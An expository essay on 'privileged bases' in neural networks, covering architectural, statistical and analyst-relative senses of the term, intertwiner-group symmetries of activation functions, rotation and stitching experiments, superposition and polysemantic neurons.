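# Privileged bases in neural networks: architectural, statistical and analyst-relative senses

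## Activation vectors, bases and three meanings of "privileged"

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes for describing a neural network's internal state that has some claim to be better than others. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights what computation it carries out. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers want to know whether single entries mean anything. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that methods that read information off single units recover nothing more than a random direction would if the axes are arbitrary, while methods that ignore the choice of axes miss real structure if the axes are privileged.

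### States, axes and features

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the products and passes on a new list. The numbers that an input produces at one place in the network are its activations there, and the whole list is an activation vector. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of graph paper, three specify a point in a room, and a thousand specify a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where the same arithmetic applies. The space of all possible activation vectors at one place in the network is its activation space.

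A basis is a set of axes that gives every point in the space exactly one list of coordinates. The native basis consists of the axes in which the computer stores the activations, one axis per unit. Other bases describe the same states equally completely. Turn a sheet of graph paper under a fixed dot and the dot's coordinates change, though the dot has not moved. A change of this kind, from one set of perpendicular axes to another with all lengths and angles intact, is a rotation. (Mathematicians say "orthogonal transformation", which also covers mirror images.)

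A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent. Nanda gives examples such as "this part of the image contains a curve" and "this text is Python code" in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Many researchers think that a network represents a feature as a direction in activation space, so that a state lies further along the direction when the feature is more strongly present. If features 1 and 2 have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the state is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The standard example comes from word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction for gender, which need not lie along any of the native axes.

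Much of the debate concerns the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one token at a time. An MLP multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Units that pass individually through such a function are neurons. Residual-stream units do not, so "coordinates" is a safer word for them, although some authors, including de Varda and colleagues, call every unit a neuron.

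### A layer with no nonlinearity

The simplest network in which the axes have no special role is one that only multiplies and adds. Suppose its internal state for some input is h = (3, 4), and the next layer computes a single output with weights w = (1, 2). The output is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11.

Rotating the state by 90 degrees sends any point (a, b) to (−b, a), so the state becomes (−4, 3). The old weights would now give the wrong output, but the same rotation turns them into (−2, 1), and the output is (−2) × (−4) + 1 × 3 = 8 + 3 = 11. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell which version was running.

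Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the general form. A two-layer linear network computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and W₁x is the internal state. If the first layer also applies any rotation O to that state and the second layer reverses it, the network computes W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x. A single unit could therefore represent any feature without changing the outputs.

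Any linear change to the state is harmless if the next layer can reverse it, not only a rotation. For example, if we double the first coordinate of the state and halve the first weight, the products still add up to 11.

| Description | State | Weights | Output | Angle between state and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native axes | (3, 4) | (1, 2) | 11 | about 10° |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | (−4, 3) | (−2, 1) | 11 | about 10° |
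| First axis stretched | (6, 4) | (0.5, 2) | 11 | about 42° |

All of this depends on the layer being linear. ReLU, a common nonlinearity, replaces every negative entry with zero, so it would change the −4 in the rotated state but leave the original state unchanged.

### Where the term comes from

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "privileged basis" to the interpretability literature in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of very small transformers. They call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions", and give ReLU as an example. They list tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as the vectors in a transformer that have a privileged basis, and remark that it makes little sense to look for "neurons" in vectors without one, such as the residual stream.

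However, they leave out the residual stream because of a symmetry, whereas their definition is about encouragement during training. They argue that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. This is the same symmetry as in the numerical example.

The later texts combine the two. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states that a nonlinearity acting on each coordinate distinguishes one basis, because it acts that way only in that basis. The paper adds that this makes it plausible, but not certain, that features will align with the axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), published a few months later, gives the version that most people cite. It states that something about the architecture, such as an activation function, "breaks the symmetry" and makes the basis directions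 special, "potentially encouraging features to align with the basis dimensions". A caption in the same paper states more firmly that in a privileged basis "there is an incentive for features to align with basis dimensions", though they may not do so.

The passage makes two claims that need separate support. The first, that an operation breaks the symmetry, is a fact about the function the network computes, and anyone can check it algebraically before training begins. The second, that features have an incentive to line up with the axes, is about what training favours. It assumes that a network performs better, or that training reaches a good solution more easily, when features lie on the axes. This assumption is reasonable, but it does not follow from the broken symmetry. Elhage and Hume's group also describe an opposing pressure, superposition, in which a network represents more features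 than it has dimensions and so cannot give each one its own axis.

Later work uses the word more loosely, though Nanda stays close to the architecture and calls a basis privileged only if one can predict from the network's structure that its coordinates will have meaning. He adds that privilege comes in degrees, because the number format and Adam, a widely used rule for updating weights in training, both slightly favour the stored axes. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) extends the term to any direction that the form of a function singles out, and counts initialisers, regularisers and optimisers among those functions. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) also requires the axes to match the structure of the training objective. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*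 (2026), the privileged frame depends on the direction of the model's current prediction, so it changes with every word the model generates.

The ambiguity of "privileged" is clearest in two consecutive sentences of a 2026 paper. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* states that the residual stream has no privileged basis, then concedes that one emerges in practice anyway. These claims contradict each other unless "privileged" changes meaning between the two sentences, in which case both make sense.

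### Three senses

An axis is architecturally privileged when the network's operations treat it differently from other directions. In an MLP layer, for example, the nonlinearity acts separately on each neuron's activation, but not on the components along another set of perpendicular directions. The test is whether one can rotate the activation vector and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the network still computes the same function. If no adjustment works, the operations distinguish the axes. This test requires no data or assumptions about what any neuron represents, and it applies to a randomly initialised layer just as it does to a trained one.

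A direction is statistically privileged when activations are distributed differently along it than along others. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) starts from Tim Dettmers's report that, in large transformers, certain residual-stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. If the axes were arbitrary, we would expect a large feature to spread thinly over all of them. Finding statistically privileged directions requires running the network on inputs and measuring its activations. If the activations form an elongated cloud, the direction of its length is statistically privileged, even if it doesn't line up with a native axis.

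A basis has analyst-relative privilege when it is special only because someone's methods or displays start there. In the earlier linear network, an analyst who prints the state sees 3 and 4, and may ask what the unit with value 3 is for. With the rotated copy of the network, which computes the same function, she would ask about a unit with value −4 instead. In both cases, she singles out the unit only because of how the program stores the activation. Nanda's "standard basis" simply means the basis in which the computer and the code hold the activation.

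A basis is architecturally privileged if the network's operations treat it differently, statistically privileged if it stands out in the data passing through the network, and privileged relative to an analyst if that is where the analyst happens to look. A basis that is privileged in one sense may or may not be privileged in the others. For example, in the idealised account of 2021, no operation distinguishes the residual stream's coordinates, yet some of them turn out to have extreme values. The apparent contradiction in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* disappears if we read its first half as a claim about architecture and its second as a claim about statistics.

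De Varda and colleagues make a different distinction, between axes that recur across independently trained systems and axes that match an interpretable property such as sentiment or grammatical number. Both kinds are identified by comparing a basis with something outside the network, either another model or a human concept. The comparison does not show why the match exists. An axis might recur in two networks because both apply the same nonlinearity to it, or because the same training rule produced the same statistics in both.

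### What it would mean for a direction to be conventional

Researchers often call non-privileged axes "arbitrary" or "a mere convention". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention, most conventionalist theories hold that there are alternatives that are in some sense equally good, and that the nature of things does not decide between them. To use "convention" here, we need to specify that sense. A choice is conventional relative to a stated class of facts if one could have chosen differently without changing any fact in that class.

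The table above shows why the class of facts matters. If the class includes only facts about the output, the choice among the three descriptions is conventional, because each gives 11. If it also includes facts about the angle between the state and the weights, the choice between the first two is still conventional, but the third differs because it stretches an axis. If it includes facts about which numbers are stored in the computer's memory, no two descriptions are interchangeable.

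Fewer facts about a layer survive as one permits a wider range of changes of coordinates. The LessWrong post *coordinate free interpretability theory* permits nearly the widest range, allowing any smooth, reversible relabelling of a layer's states, including curved ones. The facts that survive are whether the layer's function passes through some low-dimensional summary and some topology, such as whether the inputs that produce a given output form a line or a ring. Sparsity, the property that only a few connections or activations matter at a time, does not survive, because some choice of coordinates will make any layer sparse. The post concludes that interpretability needs more than this and must find grounds for narrowing the permitted changes.

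A free choice of axes doesn't make everything described in those axes conventional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Convention*, Moritz Schlick argued that because general relativity admits all coordinate systems equally, the geometry of space must be a matter of convention. Michael Friedman replied that the theory posits a definite geometry, tied to the distribution of mass and energy, whatever coordinates are used. A gender direction in a word embedding could be similar, since rotating the space changes the direction's coordinates but it still points from "man" to "woman".

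That does not show that the direction is the right one to single out. Elhage and Hume's group observe that "cat" and "car" seem to be two features, while cat + car and cat − car seem to be mixtures. But the mixtures carry the same information. Suppose a state contains cat with strength 3 and car with strength 4, and the next layer again computes 1 × cat + 2 × car = 11. The sum is 7 and the difference is −1, and weighting them by 1.5 and −0.5 gives the same output, 10.5 + 0.5 = 11. So as far as this linear layer's output is concerned, describing the state by cat and car rather than by their sum and difference is a convention.

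"Toy Models of Superposition" considers, among other definitions, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper concedes that this is slightly circular. The definition would settle by stipulation which directions count as features, because it assumes a privileged basis, the neurons of the larger network. Without such a stipulation, something else has to favour cat and car over their mixtures. The question is whether privilege in any of the three senses supplies a fact that favours them, and relative to which class of facts the choice of a feature direction would then stop being conventional.

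## Nonlinearities applied one coordinate at a time

In a linear network, the next layer can undo any rotation of the hidden state. In an MLP, a nonlinearity comes before the next layer's weights, so whether the architecture privileges the neuron axes depends on which linear changes to the nonlinearity's input those weights can still undo. We can work out these changes exactly for most activation functions in use.

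### Moving a linear map past the nonlinearity

Write z for the vector that enters the nonlinearity and σ(z) for the vector that comes out, where σ acts on each entry separately. Suppose we multiply z by an invertible matrix A (one whose effect another matrix can reverse). The nonlinearity now produces σ(Az), but the next layer's weights are set up for σ(z). The mismatch is harmless if some invertible matrix B satisfies

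σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

In that case a linear change before the nonlinearity becomes a linear change after it, which the next layer can cancel. If we replace the first layer's weights W₁ and bias b₁ (a constant vector that the layer adds) with AW₁ and Ab₁, and the next layer's weights W₂ with W₂B⁻¹, the network still computes the same function. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all A for which such a B exists the intertwiner group of σ. It is a group in the mathematical sense, so combining or reversing permitted changes always gives another permitted change.

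For a given A, there is only one candidate for B. In two dimensions, ReLU leaves the vector (1, 0) unchanged, so B must send (1, 0) to the result of applying ReLU to A's first column. Similarly, B must send (0, 1) to the result of applying ReLU to the second column. For ReLU, then, B must be A with its negative entries set to zero, and we only need to check whether this B works for every other z. Godfrey and colleagues do the calculation for six functions.

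| Function applied to each coordinate | Permitted A | Matching B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, σ(x) = x | Any invertible matrix | A |
| Sigmoid, eˣ/(1 + eˣ) | Reorderings of the coordinates | A |
| ReLU | Reorderings combined with positive rescalings | A |
| Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative entries by a slope between 0 and 1 | Same as ReLU | A |
| Gaussian bump, proportional to exp(−x²/2) | Reorderings combined with changes of sign | A with every entry made positive |
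| Power, xᵈ with d of 2 or more | Reorderings combined with any non-zero rescalings | A with every entry raised to the power d |

We can check the rescalings one coordinate at a time. Doubling the input to ReLU doubles its output. Reversing the sign of the input does not multiply the output by any constant, because at x = −1 it changes the output from 0 to 1. A sigmoid levels off at 1 as its input grows, so doubling the input does not double the output. Squaring also works with negative factors, since (−3x)² is always 9x².

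The more important pattern in the table is that, apart from the identity, no function permits a change that mixes coordinates. To see why, suppose the first new coordinate were the sum of two old ones. The equation would require

σ(z₁ + z₂) = b₁₁σ(z₁) + b₁₂σ(z₂)

for all z₁ and z₂. Now change z₁ slightly. The left side changes at a rate given by the slope of σ at z₁ + z₂, and the right side at b₁₁ times the slope of σ at z₁. The right-hand rate does not depend on z₂, so the left-hand rate can't either. But by varying z₂ we can move z₁ + z₂ anywhere on the number line, so σ would need the same slope everywhere, which makes it a straight line.

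For any other σ, each row of A can therefore have only one non-zero entry. These entries must fall in different columns because A is invertible, so A can only reorder and rescale the coordinates. Godfrey and colleagues prove this for every function that is not a straight line and has a well-defined slope at all but finitely many points, subject to a mild condition on its values at 0 and 1. Their proof also covers functions missing from the table, such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many transformers. GELU has no rescaling symmetry, so for GELU A can only reorder the coordinates.

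### Rotating a ReLU layer by 45 degrees

Godfrey and colleagues give as an example of a permitted change the matrix that sends (z₁, z₂) to (z₂, 2z₁), swapping the coordinates and doubling one of them. If z is (1, −1), the matrix gives (−1, 2) and ReLU then gives (0, 2). In the opposite order, ReLU gives (1, 0) and the matrix then gives the same result, (0, 2).

A rotation behaves differently. Turning the plane by 45 degrees sends (z₁, z₂) to (0.71z₁ − 0.71z₂, 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂), with these four results:

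| z | ReLU of z | z after rotation | ReLU of the rotated z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |

The first two rows are enough to rule out any B. The original layer gives (1, 0) in both cases, so B would have to map (1, 0) to both (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 0).

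A later matrix could still correct the difference between those two rows, since adding the rotated coordinates and multiplying by 0.71 gives 1 in both. The other rows show that this correction does not work in general. Suppose the next layer computes a single number from the hidden state with weights w₁ and w₂, and we look for new weights a and b that give the same number after the rotation. In the last row the rotated state is (0, 0), so the output is 0 whatever we choose, and w₂ must have been 0. The third row then requires 0.71b = 0, so b is 0 as well. The first two rows now require both 0.71a = w₁ and 1.41a = w₁, so a and w₁ must also be 0. New weights can therefore compensate for the rotation only if the next layer did not use the hidden state.

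All of this concerns changing the network. We can also leave a ReLU layer alone and describe it exactly in rotated axes, but the description will be more complicated. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the second row of the table describes a layer that turns (1.41, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). The same layer leaves (0, 0) unchanged, so a second coordinate of 0 can become 0.71 or stay 0, depending on the first coordinate. In these axes, we cannot work out what happens to one coordinate without knowing the other. The slope argument shows that the neuron axes are the only ones in which a ReLU layer handles one number at a time, and this is true of the layer whichever axes we use to describe it.

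This bears on an older question about whether one can describe a network by patterns of activity instead of by its units. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, wrote the chapter on neural and conceptual interpretation in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a collection on neural networks as models of the mind. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he proposed that the concepts we are conscious of correspond to patterns over many units. He thought that describing a network by these patterns could be reasonably precise when it follows explicit rules, but only approximate when it models intuition, where exact prediction requires a description of the individual units.

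Coordinatewise nonlinearities are one mechanism that could produce this result, although Smolensky's claim is about cognition and is much broader than the algebra here. In a linear network with as many patterns as units, the rules for the patterns are as simple as the rules for the units. Once we add ReLU, what happens to one pattern generally depends on how strongly the others are present, so following each pattern separately gives an incomplete account.

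### What the group fixes and what it leaves free

For ReLU, the architecture fixes the neuron axes up to order and positive scale. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the intertwiner group of ReLU consists of exactly the linear maps that send the set of neuron rays to itself, where a neuron ray is the half-line from zero along the positive side of a neuron's axis. Such a map can only reorder the rays and rescale them.

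Their theorem also lets someone who knows only the group recover the axes, because only rays along the neuron axes, in the positive or negative direction, can belong to a finite set of rays that the whole group preserves. For example, the group contains maps that multiply the first coordinate by 2, by 3, and so on without end. These move the ray through (1, 1), which points between two axes, to the rays through (2, 1), (3, 1), and so on, so any preserved set that includes this ray must be infinite.

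With a sigmoid, the architecture fixes the axes up to order alone. This permits fewer changes than ReLU does, so it preserves more structure. For example, swapping the two neurons leaves the ray through (1, 1) in place, so every change permitted with a sigmoid preserves the direction "equal activity in both neurons", while some changes permitted with ReLU do not.

The difference matters when we ask how close a feature direction is to a neuron's axis. A direction through (1, 1) makes an angle of 45 degrees with the first neuron's axis. If the layer uses ReLU, we can multiply that neuron's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network still computes the same function, but the direction now runs through (10, 1), about 6 degrees from the axis. Near-alignment with a ReLU neuron therefore means little until we fix each neuron's scale. Rescaling does not affect exact alignment,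 because a direction that lies on an axis stays on it.

Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the theorem might justify the habit of studying single neurons. They test this separately by checking whether neurons are easier to interpret than mixtures of neurons. The theorem can't be used to settle this, because it also holds for a layer with random weights.

### Testing the symmetry in trained networks

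The algebra guarantees that the next layer can undo a permitted change, but training might not find the weights that do so. A forbidden change might also do little harm in practice, since the later layers of a real network might learn to compensate for it. Godfrey and colleagues tested both possibilities on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used a simple five-layer convolutional network, in which each layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. The counterpart of a neuron in this network is a channel, which is one such set of weights together with its responses across the image.

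They first trained the network for 50 epochs (passes through the training images), to about 87% accuracy. Then they picked a layer and multiplied its weights and biases by a matrix that acted on the channels just before the ReLU. The matrix was either a random member of the ReLU group, which shuffled the channels and rescaled each by a random positive factor, or a random rotation. They froze everything up to and including that layer, trained the later layers for another 50 epochs, and recorded the drop in accuracy, which they call the rotation penalty.

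Over ten repetitions with different random seeds, the penalty was much smaller for the shuffled and rescaled networks than for the rotated ones, as the theory predicts. The later layers can learn to compensate fully for shuffling and rescaling, but after a rotation there is almost certainly no matrix that restores the old behaviour on all inputs. The researchers left out batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, so that the network would match the theory's assumptions.

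The result is good evidence that the broken symmetry affects a trained network, even when its later layers have plenty of opportunity to adapt. It is much weaker evidence that individual channels correspond to recognisable properties. The early layers had learned to produce vectors for which setting certain entries to zero was useful, and after a rotation ReLU zeroes components along different directions. We would expect that to reduce accuracy even if no single channel corresponded to a recognisable property.

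The second experiment uses model stitching to compare two networks with the same architecture that started from different random weights. The early layers of one network feed into the later layers of the other through a small connecting layer, which is the only part trained during stitching. The stitching penalty is the average accuracy of the two original networks minus the accuracy of the combined network. If the two networks differed only by a member of the intertwiner group, a connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale channels would bring the penalty to zero.

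Godfrey and colleagues stitched 32 pairs of networks, this time with batch normalisation and an accuracy of about 91%. With an unrestricted linear connecting layer, the combined network was almost as accurate as the originals. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale channels, the combined network lost less than ten percentage points at every layer except one, even though such a connecting layer has just one adjustable number per channel once the order is fixed. They also tried low-rank connecting layers, which pass the whole state through a few combined directions. For a layer with 256 channels, the narrowest of these did considerably worse than the rescaling, despite having 511 adjustable numbers rather than 256.

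The transformations that the nonlinearity permits therefore account for much, but not all, of the difference between two trained networks. If each channel in one network had a rescaled counterpart in the other, the restricted layer would have performed as well as the unrestricted one, but it performed clearly worse.

The researchers also stitched five pairs of vision transformers at points where no activation function follows the block. They expected the restricted layer to do badly there, because without a nonlinearity nothing in the architecture ties the representation to its coordinates, and it did. However, the transformers differ from the convolutional networks in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the activation function.

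### When the nonlinearity has little effect

The definition of the intertwiner group requires an equation to hold for every z, including states that the network never reaches. This may be stricter than an analyst needs. For example, if every neuron in a ReLU layer receives a positive input on all the data, ReLU changes nothing and the layer is linear on that data.

A bias can make a rotation possible by keeping the rotated states positive. For example, rotating the states (3, 1) and (2, 2) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3) and (−2, 2), and ReLU would set the negative entries to zero. Adding 5 to the first coordinate through the bias gives (4, 3) and (3, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The next layer can then subtract the 5 and rotate back. The same method works for any bounded set of positive states if the added constant is large enough. In a layer where only some neurons stay above their threshold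 on all the data, we can rotate those neurons among themselves.

Smooth functions have a similar problem. Near zero, a sigmoid is almost the straight line 0.5 + x/4. At x = 0.1 the two differ by about 0.00002, so a sigmoid layer whose inputs stayed that small could be rotated, and the next layer adjusted to compensate, with almost no change in the network's output, even though the sigmoid's intertwiner group contains only reorderings.

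The intertwiner group does not reflect differences of degree like this. Leaky ReLU is the clearest example. It equals s times the input plus (1 − s) times ordinary ReLU, where s is the slope for negative inputs, and only the ReLU term depends on the choice of basis. As s approaches 1, that term shrinks to zero, but the group is the same for a slope of 0.99 as for a slope of 0.01. At exactly 1, the group expands to include every invertible matrix.

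Godfrey and colleagues trained networks at several slopes, hoping to see this in stitching. Accuracy fell from 89.4% at a slope of 0.1 to 73.0% at 0.9 and 41.8% at 1, so they found the stitching results at the high slopes hard to interpret. The drop in accuracy suggests that these networks depended on the nonlinearity, so the "never crosses its threshold" case probably doesn't describe a whole trained network, though it could still describe some neurons.

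### Networks with spare units

The intertwiner group also excludes changes that add or remove neurons. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study the wider set that includes these changes, for networks with one hidden layer. They require the output to stay the same on every input, so none of their examples relies on a nonlinearity that has no effect on the particular inputs considered.

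An axis can be architecturally privileged without mattering to the network's output. Suppose a neuron has an outgoing weight of 4. We can replace it with two identical copies whose outgoing weights are 1 and 3, or 5 and −1, without changing the output. We can also add two new copies of any neuron, with outgoing weights 7 and −7, whose effects always cancel. Each new neuron has its own axis, and the nonlinearity acts on that axis just as it acts on the others. An analyst might correctly find that one of the new neurons responds to curves, but together the pair contributes nothing to the output.

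Theiss and colleagues prove that a broad class of such symmetries affects the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating and rescaling features, where a feature is one neuron's activity across the inputs. These operations can alter the hidden states more thoroughly than any rotation, because a rotation preserves the inner products between states. Researchers often use those inner products to measure how similarly a network represents two inputs.

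They illustrate this with small ReLU networks trained on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. By adding spare neurons, they built networks that computed exactly the same function but had almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity. They also found networks with very similar patterns that computed different functions.

A ReLU neuron switches on where its input crosses zero, and the network's output has a crease at that boundary unless the contributions of all the neurons that switch there cancel out. Theiss and colleagues call a boundary essential when these contributions do not cancel. Essential boundaries persist through every change they consider, because the output function stays the same and any equivalent network needs at least one neuron that switches at each crease.

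The boundary does not determine which side the neuron is active on, though. Take three ReLU neurons with inputs z₁, z₂ and −z₁ − z₂ and outgoing weights of 1. If we reverse the sign of all three inputs, the output stays the same:

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) + ReLU(−z₁ − z₂) = ReLU(−z₁) + ReLU(−z₂) + ReLU(z₁ + z₂).

With z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, the first network's hidden state is (2, 1, 0) and the second's is (0, 0, 3), and both outputs are 3. The outputs match because negating a ReLU neuron's input subtracts that input from its output, and here the three inputs add up to zero. The intertwiner group does not contain this change because it includes only changes that work for any surrounding weights. A particular network can have further symmetries that depend on its weights, even when, as here, it has no redundant neurons.

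The function that a network computes therefore does not determine how many neuron axes it has or which way they point. In practice, training probably narrows the choice. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours some scalings of a ReLU neuron over others that compute the same thing, though Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves it out. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which choosing the network with the smallest weights makes the pattern of similarities unique, with each feature weighted by how much it contributes to the output.

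## Whether features line up with the neuron axes

Whether features lie along the neuron axes depends on which representations training favors, so we cannot derive it from the algebra of the intertwiner group. When there are few features, a network benefits from representing each with its own neuron, but this benefit shrinks as features become more numerous and rarer.

### What a feature gains from its own neuron

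Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, A and B, each either absent (0) or present (1). If A lies along the first neuron's axis and B along the second's, the input to ReLU is (1, 0) when only A is present, (0, 1) when only B is present, and (1, 1) when both are. ReLU leaves all of these unchanged, so the next layer can read A from the first neuron and B from the second.

Now turn both feature directions by 45 degrees, so that A lies along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (0.71, −0.71).

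| Features present | Input to ReLU | Output of ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A only | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| B only | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0) |
| A and B | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

The two features are perfectly separable before the ReLU, but afterwards no weighted sum of the two neurons recovers A in every case. For the sum to be zero when B occurs alone, the first neuron's weight must be zero. But then the sum is also zero when A and B occur together, because the second neuron outputs zero.

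When a feature has its own neuron, the ReLU can also remove interference. Suppose the neuron for A picks up 0.2 from an unrelated feature C. A bias of −0.2 brings the neuron's input to 0 when only C is present and to 0.8 when only A is, so the neuron is active only if A is present. If A were spread evenly over 100 neurons, it would contribute 0.1 to each. With the same interference in each neuron, a bias large enough to remove C would also remove A.

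These examples show why people expect a coordinatewise nonlinearity to favour the axes. They also show that it would not do so when features rarely occur together, because the network then loses little by representing them off the axes. In the table, for example, the next layer could recover A from the second neuron alone if A and B never occurred together.

### More features than neurons

If a layer has to represent more features than it has neurons, some features must share neurons. How much this sharing matters depends on sparsity, meaning how often each feature is absent. Two independent features that are each present in 50% of inputs occur together in 25% of them. If each is present in 10%, they occur together in 1%.

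Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in toy models of superposition, small networks trained on artificial data. One network compresses five features of differing importance into two dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them, with a ReLU on the output. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

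The two-dimensional layer in that model has no nonlinearity of its own, so it has no neuron axes for features to line up with. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained models with a ReLU on the hidden layer. When features were dense, individual neurons represented individual features, but as features became sparser, more neurons responded to several features.

They found that a network can even compute with features that share neurons. Their test case was the absolute value, which a ReLU layer can calculate exactly as

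|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For x = −3 this gives 0 + 3 = 3. The exact calculation uses two neurons for each input, one for positive values and one for negative values. When the inputs were sparse, the trained networks handled more of them than this method allows by using the same neurons for several inputs, which introduced some error.

In the toy models, the same architecture produces features that are aligned or unaligned with the neuron axes, depending on the data. The researchers could check this because they had built the features into the data. Nobody has a list of the features in a network trained on photographs or text, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks.

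### Rotation tests on image networks

Without that list, one can still ask whether neurons look more meaningful than other directions in the same layer. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for image classifiers in *Network Dissection*. They counted a unit as interpretable if the places in an image where it responded most strongly overlapped enough with regions that people had labelled as showing a particular object, part, texture or colour. They then rotated the layer's axes at random and repeated the count. A rotation discards no information, so the count should stay about the same if the original axes have no special role. Instead, they found that individual neurons were more interpretable than random combinations of them.

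Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test to find out whether the nonlinearity was responsible. They used the standard ResNet-50, an image network in which each block of layers adds its result to a running total and then applies a ReLU to that total. They compared it with a modified ResNet-50 without this ReLU, and with ConvNeXt, a later design that also has no activation function at that point. In the networks without the activation function, interpretability did not fall when they moved from single units to linear combinations.

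This is the best evidence that architectural privilege causes features to align with the axes. The ConvNeXt result would be weak evidence on its own, because ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in many ways, but the modified ResNet-50 differs in the operation that should matter according to the theory.

Both experiments are weak tests, however, because they compare neurons with random directions. A typical random direction in a layer with hundreds of neurons is a mixture of nearly all of them. Neurons could easily do better than such mixtures and still do much worse than carefully chosen directions. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared single neurons with directions that an algorithm had learned from the activity of a whole layer. Across three experiments with a pool of 560 participants, people found the learned directions easier to interpret,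 and the difference was greater in the deepest layers.

These results are compatible. Features tend to line up with the axes enough to make neurons better than random directions, but a search over all directions still finds better ones.

### Neurons that respond to several things

The usual explanation for why individual neurons often don't match single features is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes one neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, includes similar cases from a small version of Google's Gemma model. One neuron responds to chemistry, biology and passages about software,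 and another to mathematical notation and everyday prose.

Superposition would produce neurons like these, but so could other things. *MonoQPM* (2026) discusses an image classifier whose structure prevents superposition in its final features, yet some of those features still look polysemantic. Calling concepts "unrelated" is also a human judgement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the concepts that share a neuron as appearing unrelated "from a human perspective", and says that a network may use concepts people have no words for.

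Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped popularise the idea of superposition, but in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) he argues that researchers misread the evidence for it. His main example is a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he now interprets the neuron as detecting a pointed, V-shaped contour. It also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

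This interpretation is persuasive because it makes predictions about new images. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to the face of a Dobermann. No one would have expected either result from a list of "cats" and "cars".

Cammarata's view also complicates the claim that "cat" and "car" are features while cat + car is a mixture. If this view is right, the direction that looked like cat + car was itself a feature, and people described it using the wrong concepts. The neuron could then line up exactly with a feature even though the direction for "cat" spans many neurons. Whether features follow the axes therefore depends partly on which properties we count as features.

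Cammarata's other mechanism, which he calls recursive generalization, is harder to test. He suggests that a neuron first learns one pattern and then learns offshoots of it. In passages that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he describes a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also describes a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr".

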